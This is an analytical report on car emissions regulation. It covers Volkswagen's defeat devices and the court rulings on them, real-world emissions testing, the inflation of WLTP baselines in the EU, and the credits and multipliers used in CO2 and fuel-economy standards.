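EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and settle civil claims for another $1.5 billion. The two payments come to about $7,300 per affected car in the United States, over 100 times the 1998 civil penalty per truck engine, although part of the money settled customs and financial claims. Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the scandal had cost Volkswagen over €32 billion by July 2026, including compensation and buybacks.

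### How the software told a test from a road

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the software of the engine control unit, the computer that controls fuel injection and exhaust cleaning. They worked from software files and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the fuel, oil and coolant were within set ranges. If they were, it kept the emissions controls fully on in case a test was under way. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. An official test follows a public speed pattern, so the distance covered after each minute is known in advance. The American city test covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes, while a driver at 110 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under 10. The software stored upper and lower distance limits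 for several such patterns. Once the distance driven was outside the limits for all of them, the software switched to road settings.

The software only had to avoid mistaking a test for a road, which would have exposed the cheating. If it mistook a road for a test, the car merely ran cleanly for a while. Some versions from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, because a car on rollers drives straight ahead.

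Exhaust gas recirculation sends some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but produces more soot. Road settings could reduce this recirculation. New York State said in its complaint against Volkswagen that the company's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000. Replacing filters or fitting better ones would have cost money.

Contag and colleagues built a program that searched for the distance check automatically. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of the roughly 925 Volkswagen software files it analysed, and at least one of the stored patterns was active in 333 of them. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. A timer is harder to classify because it does not compare the car's behaviour with a test. In both cases they found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control units, had written the code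 and that the carmakers had switched it on.

### Thermal windows

Many European diesels clean their exhaust fully only within a range of outdoor temperatures, called a thermal window. Carmakers say that recirculating exhaust in cold air leaves deposits that clog valves and coolers. This problem is real, but the official NEDC test ran at 20 to 30°C, so a car could clean its exhaust less on cold days without affecting its test result.

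The EU Court of Justice read the engine-protection exception narrowly. In December 2020 it ruled that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not clogging or ageing. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagen cars whose exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres of altitude. Europe's average temperature is about 14°C, just below that range. The Court held that this was a defeat device, and that a manufacturer could justify it only by an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger the driver. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year.

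Later rulings dealt with compensation. In March 2023 the Court held that buyers must be able to claim damages from the maker. In August 2025 it added that a maker could not escape liability just because the authorities had approved the car, though national courts could limit the compensation as long as it remained adequate. In May 2025 a German criminal court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud over the original scandal and sent two of them to prison.

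### The English ruling of 2026

Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests* describes a 2020 English ruling against Volkswagen in a case brought by 86,000 motorists. A much larger case, with about 1.6 million claimants, later went to trial against other makers, whose cars mostly lacked test recognition as obvious as Volkswagen's. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën.

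On 10 July 2026 the makers largely won. The summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) says that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Higher emissions on the road were not enough. Both sides had agreed that these cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test. The judge, Sara Cockerill, declined to follow the EU Court's 2022 ruling. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) says she considered that ruling poorly reasoned and based on a factual error by the referring court.

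She did find against one Mercedes device, which the company had removed in a December 2015 update, and one fuel-injection strategy in older Peugeot-Citroën cars. The Mercedes finding shows how much a device's legality depends on its purpose. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the judge said that this device did not make the emission controls less effective. A thermal window that greatly increases pollution can therefore be lawful in England while a device with no proven effect on emissions is not.

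The broader definition would have caught more devices, including some from each of the main defendants. Most of the allegations would still have failed, partly because the claimants had not proved that the software reduced the controls' effectiveness. The judge found that reading the software was usually not enough without test data, and that the tests were hard to interpret.

Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal in October, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly. The ruling does let individual buyers sue over a proven defeat device, but they must still show what they lost. Mercedes has argued that its customers lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

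### Excess pollution and deaths

Researchers estimate the health damage in several steps, each of which adds uncertainty. They multiply the excess NOx per kilometre by the distance driven, use an atmospheric model to work out how much ozone and fine particle pollution that NOx forms, and then apply the death rates that epidemiologists associate with exposure to those pollutants.

A team led by Steven Barrett at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2015 that about 37,000 tonnes of excess NOx from the American Volkswagens had caused 59 early deaths, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. The 1990s truck engines did more damage because there were more of them and they ran longer distances. Coglianese and Nash say in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the truck engines' excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

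Much of the world's excess diesel pollution comes from causes other than defeat devices. A 2017 study in *Nature*, led by Susan Anenberg, compared road emissions with official limits in 11 large markets and attributed about 38,000 early deaths in 2015 to 4.6 million tonnes of excess NOx. The excess includes emissions from every diesel that exceeded its limit on the road, whether or not the maker had broken the law, and trucks and buses contributed most of it.

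### Testing on the road

Europe had begun work on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. Under the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) procedure, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, covering roughly equal distances in town, on rural roads and on motorways. The test can take place at temperatures from −7 to 35°C, so most thermal windows no longer cover the full range of test conditions.

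Legislators multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor to get the limit on the road. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, it worked like this:

| Newly approved models from | Conformity factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The later factors allow only for error in the portable instruments. The first factor also gave carmakers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it in court as an unlawful weakening of the limit and won in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned the decision in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

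Diesels approved under the road test are much cleaner than earlier ones. The German Environment Agency estimated in 2019 that cars built to the Euro 5 standard, with a laboratory limit of 180 milligrams, emitted about 950 on the road, while the first diesels to pass RDE emitted about 50. The new cars had had little time to age, which makes the difference look somewhat larger, but wear is unlikely to explain most of it. Better equipment, including urea injection, accounts for much of the improvement. Both the BMW X5 and the Passat had urea injection in the West Virginia tests, so the road test also mattered because it gave makers a reason to keep the equipment working.

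### Is a performance rule only as good as its test?

*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) uses the truck engines to support Coglianese's argument that performance standards give firms freedom that also helps them pass a test without achieving its purpose. The test in effect becomes the rule, because the law can enforce only what the regulator measures.

A product can pass a test but fail at the test's purpose even when its maker intends no deceit. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes early American airbags, which makers designed to pass a crash test with dummies the size of an average man. The airbags killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

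Regulators can partly fix this problem by making tests less predictable. A week after the Volkswagen announcement, EPA said it would screen cars for defeat devices from then on, and CARB told carmakers it would use enhanced test procedures. Examiners can, for instance, start the official cycle with a warm engine or change the order of its phases. If a car has no defeat device, its emissions should change by roughly the amount engineers would predict. A sudden jump suggests that the software has stopped recognising the test. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) sets out a seven-step version of this approach and tries it on two Mercedes C-Class cars. Roadside sensors can also measure passing vehicles without warning, as in *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024).

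Unpredictable tests are harder to repeat and to apply fairly than fixed ones. A fixed, public test treats every maker alike, and anyone with a laboratory can repeat it. Road results vary with weather and traffic, so a regulator has to allow a margin of error or risk punishing an honest firm. One solution is to keep the fixed test for approval and use unpredictable tests to choose which cars to investigate.

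Large penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose cheating saves a maker $300 per car and regulators catch one cheat in twenty. The penalty then has to exceed $6,000 per car to make cheating unprofitable. By that measure, Volkswagen's American penalties were large enough and the civil penalties of 1998 were far too small, even though the truck makers also had to pay for cleaner engines. But a penalty deters only conduct that the courts treat as illegal, and courts in England and the EU now differ on whether thermal windows are illegal.

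## Changing the test: how the move from NEDC to WLTP rewarded high starting values

When Europe replaced the NEDC with the WLTP, it had to convert its CO2 targets from the old laboratory test to the new one. It based the conversion on the figures carmakers reported for cars sold in 2020. A maker that reported a high WLTP figure that year got a looser target for the following years, even if its cars were no different.

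### Why one conversion factor was not enough

The EU's target for 2020 was an average of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre under the NEDC. Most cars get a higher figure under the WLTP, but the increase varies. Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020) compared the two figures for cars registered in 2018 in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*. The WLTP figure was on average 25% higher for diesels and 19% higher for petrol cars. If the EU had raised every target by 21%, the targets would have become harder to meet for makers of diesels and easier for makers of petrol cars.

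EU law therefore required the conversion to be comparably strict for different carmakers. That meant keeping some of the old test's leniency, because the EU had based the 95-gram target on a test with loopholes.

### Simulating the old test

From September 2018 nearly all new cars had to go through the WLTP, but until the end of 2020 the EU still used NEDC values to judge whether makers met their targets. To avoid testing every car twice, the European Commission supplied a program called CO2MPAS, which estimates a car's NEDC result from its WLTP test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* sets out the procedure.

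The approval authority enters the car's gear ratios, engine power and weight into CO2MPAS, along with recordings from the WLTP test such as the engine's speed at each second. CO2MPAS simulates the car on both tests, and the authority subtracts the difference between the two simulated results from the laboratory's WLTP result. Suppose the laboratory measured 120 grams, and the program gives 118 for the WLTP and 100 for the NEDC. The NEDC reference value is 120 − 18 = 102 grams. Using the difference removes some of the program's error, because a simulation that is 2 grams too low on both tests still gives 102.

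The simulation kept some of the NEDC's favourable conditions. It assumed a laboratory at 25°C and a battery that was at least 99% full at the start.

The maker declared its own NEDC value, which the authority accepted if the reference value was no more than 4% higher. With a reference of 102 grams, the maker could declare as little as about 98 grams. If it wanted to declare less, it could ask for a physical NEDC test. The European Commission later required physical tests for all hybrids.

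About one in ten accepted values was randomly selected for a physical check. If the result was more than 4% above the declared value, the Commission could raise the maker's fleet-wide average emissions. The increase was the average deviation in the tested car families, weighted by sales. For example, if checks on two equally popular families found deviations of 2% and 6%, the maker's average, which also covered cars that nobody had checked, would rise by 4%.

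This was a sensible deterrent against NEDC values that were too low. It did nothing to discourage WLTP values that were too high.

### How a high figure loosened later targets

From 2021 to 2024 each maker had its own WLTP target. Leaving out an adjustment for changes in the weight of its cars, the formula that Suarez and colleagues give is

2021 target = W × T / N

where W is the maker's average declared WLTP value in 2020, T is its NEDC target for that year and N is its average NEDC value. A maker whose cars were 3% above the old target would also be 3% above the new one.

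Suppose a maker is exactly on its NEDC target of 95 grams, and its cars emit 115 grams in a laboratory WLTP test. The rules set no upper limit on the WLTP value the maker can declare. The table compares an accurate declaration of 115 grams with one of 120 grams, and shows what a later 15% cut would require if the EU calculated it from the same figures.

| | Declares 115 g | Declares 120 g |
|---|---|---|
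| Target from 2021 | 115 g | 120 g |
| Target after a 15% cut | 97.75 g | 102 g |
| Actual cut from the measured 115 g | 15% | 11.3% |

The maker gains only when it drops the margin in 2021, because while it declares 120 grams, its results are as inflated as its target. It could then declare 115 grams after three tests, or about 116 after one, and be 4 to 5 grams below its target without selling a cleaner car. At the EU's fine of €95 per gram, this saves roughly €370 to €475 per car for a maker that would otherwise miss its target by at least that many grams.

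More generally, if makers inflate the baseline by a share i and the law requires a cut of r, the real cut is

r − i(1 − r)

If the baseline is inflated by 5%, a 15% cut is really a 10.75% cut, and a 55% cut is really 52.75%. Inflation therefore weakens modest targets the most. It has no effect on a 100% cut, which the EU has set for 2035, because the result is zero grams from any baseline. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken that target to 90%, or 11 grams per kilometre, still measured from the 2021 baseline, according to ICCT (2025). At 90%, 5% inflation would add only about half a gram per kilometre.

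### What the Commission found in 2018

The Commission had proposed its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts because it did not yet have enough WLTP data to set them in grams. In July 2018 it said that makers might be inflating the starting values from which those cuts would be measured. Müller (2018), in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*, reports that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% above measured ones, and up to 13% above for some models. The Commission also had "some evidence" that makers set up their cars differently for the two tests to get a high WLTP result and a low NEDC one.

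The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) had obtained the Commission's internal paper, which drew on about 100 vehicle approvals. T&E's *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) describes three of the methods for raising WLTP results. Some cars started the test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. In some, the start-stop system did not work during the test, and in others a different pattern of gear changes kept the engine speed higher.

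These methods raised the measured value by about 5% before the maker added anything to its declaration. In an example from Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*, a car that should measure 100 grams measures 105, and its maker declares about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5 grams, only 6.5% below the true starting value.

Carmakers denied any manipulation. The German industry association said that reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive, which was a reasonable argument because many countries tax cars by their CO2 figures. T&E argued instead that the makers must have colluded, since a maker inflating its figures alone would lose sales to its rivals.

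The 2021 formula can explain the high WLTP values without collusion. Each maker's target depended on its own declarations, so it could gain from declaring high values regardless of what its rivals did. France and Britain also kept taxing new cars by their NEDC values until spring 2020, which reduced the tax disadvantage of a high WLTP figure.

Makers probably added some of the 4.5% margin as a precaution. Authorities check production cars against the declared value, so a maker that declares exactly what it measured risks failing. Chatzipanagi and colleagues found in the approval documents for 166 car families that about 70% had margins below 5%, while 4% had margins above 10%. Nobody can say how much of the average margin was caution without similar data from a period when makers had no reason to inflate their declared values.

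### Measured values for the 2025 baseline

The European Commission changed the rules in December 2018. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required makers to report, for every new car registered in 2020, a value taken from the laboratory measurements, without adding a margin of their own. Start-stop and other fuel-saving systems had to operate in both tests if they were meant to function during testing. If the authority couldn't confirm that a WLTP test had met these conditions, the maker generally had to repeat the test.

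Under the regulation, if a maker failed to report, the Commission would normally give every car in the family the measured value of the family's lowest-emitting version. Withholding data would therefore tend to tighten the later targets.

In 2019 the EU adopted a law that calculates the targets for 2025 and 2030 from these measured values. Suarez and colleagues, at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, matched measured and declared values for 11.4 million cars and found that the declared values were on average 4.8% higher. The table applies their average WLTP-to-NEDC ratios to the 95-gram target.

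| WLTP values used | Ratio to NEDC | 95 g becomes | After a 15% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1.211 | 115.0 g | 97.8 g |
| Measured | 1.157 | 109.9 g | 93.4 g |

The official calculation weights makers by their 2021 registrations and gives slightly different results, 110.1 grams for the baseline and 93.6 for the 2025 target. Using measured values therefore made the 2025 target more than 4 grams stricter.

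Carmakers still supplied the measured values, but had to take them from the test results in official approval certificates. The researchers excluded 74,841 cars whose measured values were higher than their declared values, which the rules do not allow. They had usable data for only 17% of Jaguar Land Rover's cars, but different assumptions about the rest changed the baseline by less than 0.05%.

### How much inflation remained

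The targets for 2021 to 2024 still depended on declared values. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2087* (2022) gave each maker the figures for calculating its targets, so the average margin of 4.8% stayed in the targets for four years.

The margin also differed between makers. Hyundai and Kia declared values less than 2% above their measurements on average, while Seat and Ford's German subsidiary declared values over 6% above. If two makers both had a 95-gram NEDC target and both measured 115 grams, margins of 2% and 6% would give them WLTP targets of 117.3 and 121.9 grams, so the more accurate maker would get the stricter target. How much the others gained depends on how far they cut their margins after 2020, which is hard to establish because the duty to report measured values for every car covered only 2020.

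According to the same decision, the final correction factors were equal to one for all makers, so the Commission did not raise anyone's 2020 emissions after the random checks. This is weak evidence that the baseline was sound, because the checks tested only for NEDC values that were too low and allowed a 4% deviation.

A low NEDC value also loosens the later target, because the formula divides by it. Suppose the maker in the first example has an NEDC reference value of 98.8 grams but uses the 4% tolerance to declare 95, which meets its 2020 target. If its WLTP value is 115 grams, its new target is also 115 grams, instead of the 110.6 it would have received by declaring 98.8. The 2025 baseline has the same weakness, since it combines measured WLTP values with declared NEDC ones. But the old rules also allowed a 4% tolerance, so the EU could argue that it was preserving the target's original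 strictness.

There is some evidence that the worst manipulation of the measurements had stopped by 2020. T&E had expected unmanipulated WLTP values to be 10% to 15% above NEDC values, but found a 36% difference in a sample of 24 versions of five models. The measured difference across the 2020 fleet was 15.7%, just above T&E's expected range. However, T&E's sample may have been unrepresentative, and earlier Joint Research Centre studies had predicted an increase of up to 25%, so there was no agreed figure for the difference to expect without manipulation.

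The Commission adopted the 93.6-gram target for 2025 in August 2023, together with its decision on makers' results for 2021. The margins that makers added to their WLTP values therefore no longer affect the baseline, though any remaining distortion in the tests or the NEDC values still does.

### Who should report a baseline

Whoever reports a baseline should not gain from its size. A regulator can follow this rule by using data from before it announced the policy, or by having someone other than the firms take the measurements. If it has to rely on the firms, it can at least make missing data count against them, as the Commission did.

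Pooling the data also helps, because the 2025 baseline is an average across makers and each maker has much less influence over it than over its own 2021 target. BMW accounted for about 7% of the registrations in the calculation. If BMW alone had inflated its measured values by 5%, the 2025 target would have risen by only about 0.3 grams, and its rivals would have benefited too. Pooling is less useful if all the makers inflate their figures, so T&E's worry about collusion is more justified in that case.

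The EU's carbon market had a similar problem when it opened in 2005. Governments gave factories and power stations free emission allowances, often based on the firms' own reports of past emissions and on forecasts of growth, so a firm that reported higher emissions could expect more allowances. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions in 2005 had been about 4% below the number of allowances, and the price of an allowance fell by more than half within weeks. Some of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions, so it is not an exact measure of how much the reports and forecasts were inflated.

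For the period from 2008, the Commission used verified 2005 emissions to reduce the number of allowances governments could hand out. Those figures were more trustworthy partly because firms had to surrender an allowance for every tonne they reported, so overstating their emissions would have cost them money.

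## Credits and multipliers in fleet CO2 and fuel economy standards

Regulators adjust a carmaker's average test result with credits before comparing it with the carmaker's target. These credits reward technologies that regulators want to encourage or savings that the test does not measure. ICCT's *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe* (2021) puts the average new car of 2020 at 108 grams of CO2 per kilometre under the NEDC. Credits and similar provisions lowered that to 96 grams, just above the 95-gram target.

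### Fleet averages and super-credits

The EU's CO2 targets, like Japan's fuel economy targets, apply to the average across a carmaker's fleet, so a carmaker can sell a car that emits 150 grams per kilometre if it sells enough cleaner ones. Carmakers can also form a pool, which the EU treats as a single carmaker. Fiat Chrysler, for example, pooled with Tesla, whose electric cars lowered their joint average.

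EU rules have also used super-credits, which count one low-emission car as several. *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) counted a car that emitted less than 50 grams of CO2 per kilometre as 2 cars in 2020, 1.67 in 2021 and 1.33 in 2022. Many plug-in hybrids qualified because their utility factor, the assumed share of driving done on electricity, was too high.

Suppose a maker sells 90 petrol cars that emit 110 grams and 10 electric cars that emit nothing. Its true average is

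(90 × 110) / 100 = 99 grams

If each electric car counts twice, the same emissions are spread over 110 cars:

(90 × 110) / 110 = 90 grams

Super-credits would lower the maker's average by 9 grams without any change to its cars. But the EU capped the total benefit at 7.5 grams per maker over the three years, so the maker's official average for 2020 would be 91.5 grams, and it would have no super-credits left for 2021 or 2022. Even eight electric cars in every hundred would have used up the cap in 2020, and most makers did use it up that year.

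A maker with only three electric cars per hundred would have used 3.1 grams of its cap and kept the remainder for later. The EU switched from the NEDC test to the WLTP in 2021, so the European Commission also needed a formula to convert the unused part of the cap. If a maker's super-credits for 2020 came to 3 grams under the NEDC and 3.6 under the WLTP, it had used 40% of its cap. Its full cap was equivalent to 9 grams under the WLTP, so it could still use 60% of that, or 5.4 grams.

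### What the provisions were worth in 2020

Several other provisions helped makers in 2020. Smaller makers could apply for looser targets, and every maker could exclude the highest-emitting 5% of its cars from its average. The table shows the total fines for cars registered that year as each provision is added to those above it.

| Provision added | Total fines (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
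| Looser targets for smaller makers | 12.2 |
| Pooling | 10.6 |
| Leaving out the highest-emitting 5% | 6.1 |
| Super-credits | 0.7 |
| Credits for savings outside the test | 0.5 |

Super-credits removed €5.4 billion of fines, more than any other provision. The amount attributed to each provision depends partly on the order in which they are added to the calculation, because one added late has fewer fines left to remove. Makers would not actually have paid €12.7 billion under a stricter rule, because they planned their sales knowing about the credits and would otherwise have sold more electric cars or fewer large ones. Even with these provisions, six makers and two pools, including Volkswagen's, missed their targets, according to the European Commission.

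### Savings that the test misses

Laboratories test cars with the headlights off, so more efficient headlights do not improve the official CO2 figure even though they save fuel on the road. The EU gives credit for such savings as "eco-innovations" if the official test does not already cover them, other EU law does not require the technology, and an independent certified body verifies the result. The credits could lower a maker's average by up to 7 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The cap fell to 6 grams in 2025 and will fall to 4 in 2030.

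Suppose LED headlights use 50 watts less than older ones and drivers have them on 30% of the time, so the average saving is 15 watts. At 45 kilometres an hour, generating that electricity on board would take about 0.00013 litres of petrol per kilometre, which emits 0.3 grams of CO2. A laboratory can measure the 50 watts, but the 30% is an assumption about how people drive.

By 2020 more than six million new cars a year had an approved eco-innovation, but the average saving was about 1 gram of CO2 per kilometre. The European Commission then multiplied each maker's savings by 1.9 in 2021, 1.7 in 2022 and 1.5 in 2023, apparently to ease the switch to the WLTP. A saving of 0.5 grams per kilometre therefore counted as 0.95 in 2021, although the car saved no more fuel.

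The United States called its version off-cycle credits. From model year 2014, EPA offered a menu of technologies with fixed credits that makers could claim without testing their own cars. A stop-start system earned up to 2.5 grams per mile for a car and 4.4 for a light truck. Window glass that keeps the cabin cooler, reducing air conditioning use, earned a car up to 2.9 grams. EPA capped the menu credits at an average of 10 grams per mile across a maker's fleet and raised the cap to 15 grams from 2023. For a technology outside the menu, the maker had to supply test results or propose its own method for public comment.

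The menu avoided much testing, but its values came from simulations and engineering estimates. A stop-start system saves much more in city traffic than on a motorway, and nothing if the driver switches it off. The credit could still be right on average, but there is little public evidence from cars in use to confirm it. A saving of 2.5 grams per mile is only 1% of the emissions of a car that emits 250 grams per mile, and differences between drivers are far larger, so a study would need a great many cars to detect it.

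### Cars that could burn ethanol

A 1988 US law gave carmakers a credit for flexible-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85% ethanol. This credit was much less closely tied to real savings. The formula counted a gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of fuel, roughly its petrol content, and assumed that the cars ran on E85 half the time.

Take a car that achieves 25 mpg on petrol and 18 on E85. Dividing 18 by 0.15 gives 120 mpg, and the official figure is the harmonic average of 25 and 120:

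1 / (0.5/25 + 0.5/120) = 41.4 mpg

Few filling stations sold E85 and most owners seldom bought it, so in practice the car achieved about 25 mpg on petrol. The credit could raise a maker's fleet average by up to 1.2 mpg until 2014, after which the limit fell in steps to zero by 2020. For many years the standard for cars was 27.5 mpg. A maker that used the full credit could meet it with cars that averaged 26.3 mpg, which burn 4.6% more fuel per mile than cars that average 27.5.

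Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used this credit to estimate the cost of improving fuel economy, which carmakers normally keep private. A carmaker minimizing its costs will use the credit until gaining another mile per gallon through it costs as much as gaining one through real improvements. Outsiders can therefore estimate the cost of real improvements from the observable cost of equipping a car to run on E85, about $100 to $200.

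In a fleet of 100 cars like the one above, equipping about ten of them for E85 raises the official average from 25 to 26 mpg. That costs $1,000 to $2,000, or $10 to $20 for each car in the fleet. Anderson and Sallee, using industry data, estimate $9 to $27 per car. Both estimates are lower than the fine at the time, which was $55 per car for each mile per gallon below the standard.

The method works only for makers that used the credit without reaching its limit. Its estimate of the cost of a slightly stricter standard in those years is also a poor guide to the cost of a much stricter one. Still, it suggests that the credit saved makers little money per extra gallon of fuel it allowed, since real improvements in fuel economy would have been cheap.

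### Converting electricity into miles per gallon

An electric car burns no petrol, so American fuel economy rules need a conversion factor to give it an mpg figure. The Department of Energy sets this petroleum-equivalency factor in watt-hours per gallon. Its 2000 version started from the energy in a gallon of petrol, 33,705 watt-hours. It then allowed for losses in power stations, in transmission lines, and in refining and delivering petrol:

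33,705 × 0.328 × 0.924 / 0.830 = 12,307 watt-hours per gallon

The department then divided the result by 0.15, which raised the factor to 82,049. It took the 0.15, called the fuel content factor, from the rules for ethanol cars, where it reflects the petrol in E85. Electricity contains no petrol, so dividing by 0.15 served only as an incentive to make electric cars.

In March 2024 the department decided to phase out the fuel content factor and lower the overall conversion factor to 28,996 by model year 2030. The table applies each value to an electric car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile, and to fleets in which every other car gets 35 mpg.

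| Watt-hours per gallon | The electric car's mpg | Fleet average, 10% electric | Fleet average, 50% electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,307 (energy losses only, 2000) | 49 | 36.0 | 40.9 |
| 28,996 (2024 rule, from 2030) | 116 | 37.6 | 53.8 |
| 82,049 (2000 rule) | 328 | 38.4 | 63.3 |

Cutting the factor by 65% lowers the fleet average by only 0.8 mpg when 10% of cars are electric, but by 9.5 mpg when half are. The effect is small at 10% because the average is based on fuel burned per mile, and a car rated at 116 mpg already adds very little fuel. A generous factor therefore did little harm while electric cars were rare, but it would weaken the standard considerably as they became common.

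States led by Iowa and a business association challenged the 2024 rule, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, struck it down. The court held that the law did not allow the department to use the fuel content factor for electricity, even during a phase-out. The 2000 rule relied more heavily on the same factor, so the court's reasoning also undermines the older, more generous value.

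### Why multipliers can raise emissions

If a carmaker that exactly meets its fleet standard sells one more electric car in place of a petrol car, its average CO2 emissions fall. It can then sell larger or less efficient petrol cars until the average is back at the limit, so total emissions don't change. Michalek, Jenn and Azevedo call this leakage in *Unintended Consequences* and point out that extra credits for electric cars increase it.

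The size of the amplification follows from the arithmetic of the average. If the standard is S grams per kilometre, and n of a maker's N cars are electric and count m times, the maker complies as long as its cars' combined emissions per kilometre do not exceed

S × (N + (m − 1)n)

Without a multiplier, m is 1 and the limit is S × N, however many electric cars the maker sells. With a multiplier, each electric car sold in place of a petrol car raises the limit by (m − 1) × S. If the standard is 95 grams per kilometre and each electric car counts twice, the limit rises by 95 grams per kilometre for each one, or 19 tonnes over 200,000 kilometres. Under the European cap, the limit stopped rising this way once a maker had gained the maximum 7.5 grams.

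Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek (2016), in *Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, derived a fuller formula for the American rules, which counted each electric car twice from 2017 to 2019. They found that each alternative-fuel vehicle sold in place of a conventional one raised the fleet's lifetime emissions by 0 to 60 tonnes of CO2, depending on vehicle type and year. For all vehicles sold from 2012 to 2025, they estimated a total increase of 30 to 70 million tonnes. The true effect could be 30% to 40% larger, because cars burn more fuel on the road than in laboratory tests.

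Credits for flexible-fuel cars, which expired in 2016, accounted for the largest share of that increase, more than credits for electric cars. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, and if each emits 50 tonnes over its life, the vehicles sold in those 14 years emit about 11 billion tonnes. The credits would have added less than 1% to that total. The estimate of the increase also assumes that makers let their fleets emit as much as the standard allows. A maker that would have beaten its target anyway has no reason to sell dirtier cars because it earned a credit, unless it can sell the surplus credits to another maker.

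California and several other states also required makers to sell zero-emission cars. Each electric car sold to meet these mandates earned federal credits, which its maker could use to sell higher-emitting cars anywhere in the country. *Alternative-fuel-vehicle policy interactions increase U.S. greenhouse gas emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2019) estimates that the mandates and federal credits together added about 100 million tonnes of CO2 over the same model years, compared with a plain federal standard. *Technology innovation and environmental outcomes of road transportation policy instruments*, a review of such interactions, uses the term "backfire" for two policies that do worse together than the better one does alone.

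Removing the credits would end the amplification but not the leakage. A tax on the damage from each litre of fuel would avoid both, because drivers of less efficient cars would pay for their emissions regardless of the manufacturer's average. Michalek and colleagues consider such a tax efficient but note that it has little public support.

### Do credits bring electric cars to market sooner?

The main defence of these credits is that they may be worth higher emissions now if they speed up a change that cuts emissions much more later. Early sales let makers gain experience and give investors a reason to build charging stations. Michalek himself accepts that encouraging these vehicles could be worthwhile in the long run, depending on how much early sales affect sales after 2025 (reported in Moore, 2016, *Federal Policy Reverses Benefits of Alternative Fuel Vehicles*).

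Super-credits returned in Europe in 2020, along with the new 95-gram target. According to EUbusiness, zero- and low-emission cars rose from 3.5% of new registrations in 2019 to 11.6% in 2020. It is unclear how much of the rise, if any, super-credits caused, because the target began to apply in the same year and several governments increased their subsidies for electric cars.

For a maker above its target in 2020, counting an electric car a second time saved roughly €9,000 in fines, because it allowed about 95 more grams at €95 each. This was a strong reason to sell one more electric car, but once the maker reached the 7.5-gram cap, the next one earned no additional credit. The cap limited the harm from super-credits, but because most makers reached it in 2020, super-credits probably also caused fewer additional sales than their €5.4 billion value suggests.

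Credits might also make stricter standards possible later. *Cleaning up while Changing Gears*, a 2024 study of American electric cars, notes that higher sales could make a government more willing or able to tighten its standards, but does not estimate this effect. Europe's experience fits the idea. In 2023, after electric cars had become much more common, the EU raised its required cut for 2030 from 37.5% to 55%. But it was also raising its climate targets across the economy, which would have put pressure on car standards anyway.

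A small later benefit would be enough to offset the extra emissions that super-credits allowed. A maker that used its full super-credits in 2020 could let that year's cars emit 7.5 grams more CO2 per kilometre. If the credits led to standards just 1 gram per kilometre stricter for eight years, and sales stayed similar, the savings would offset those extra emissions. No study has shown that the credits led to stricter standards.

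From 2025 the EU replaced the multiplier with a looser CO2 target for makers that sell many low-emission cars. According to Suarez and colleagues, the target rises by 1% for each percentage point by which these cars exceed 25% of a maker's sales, up to a maximum of 5%. If a maker has a 30% share and a basic target of 93.6 grams per kilometre, its cars may therefore average 98.3. Low-emission cars already made up about 23% of sales in 2022, so makers receive part of this reward for sales they would have made anyway.

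### American and European credits in late 2026

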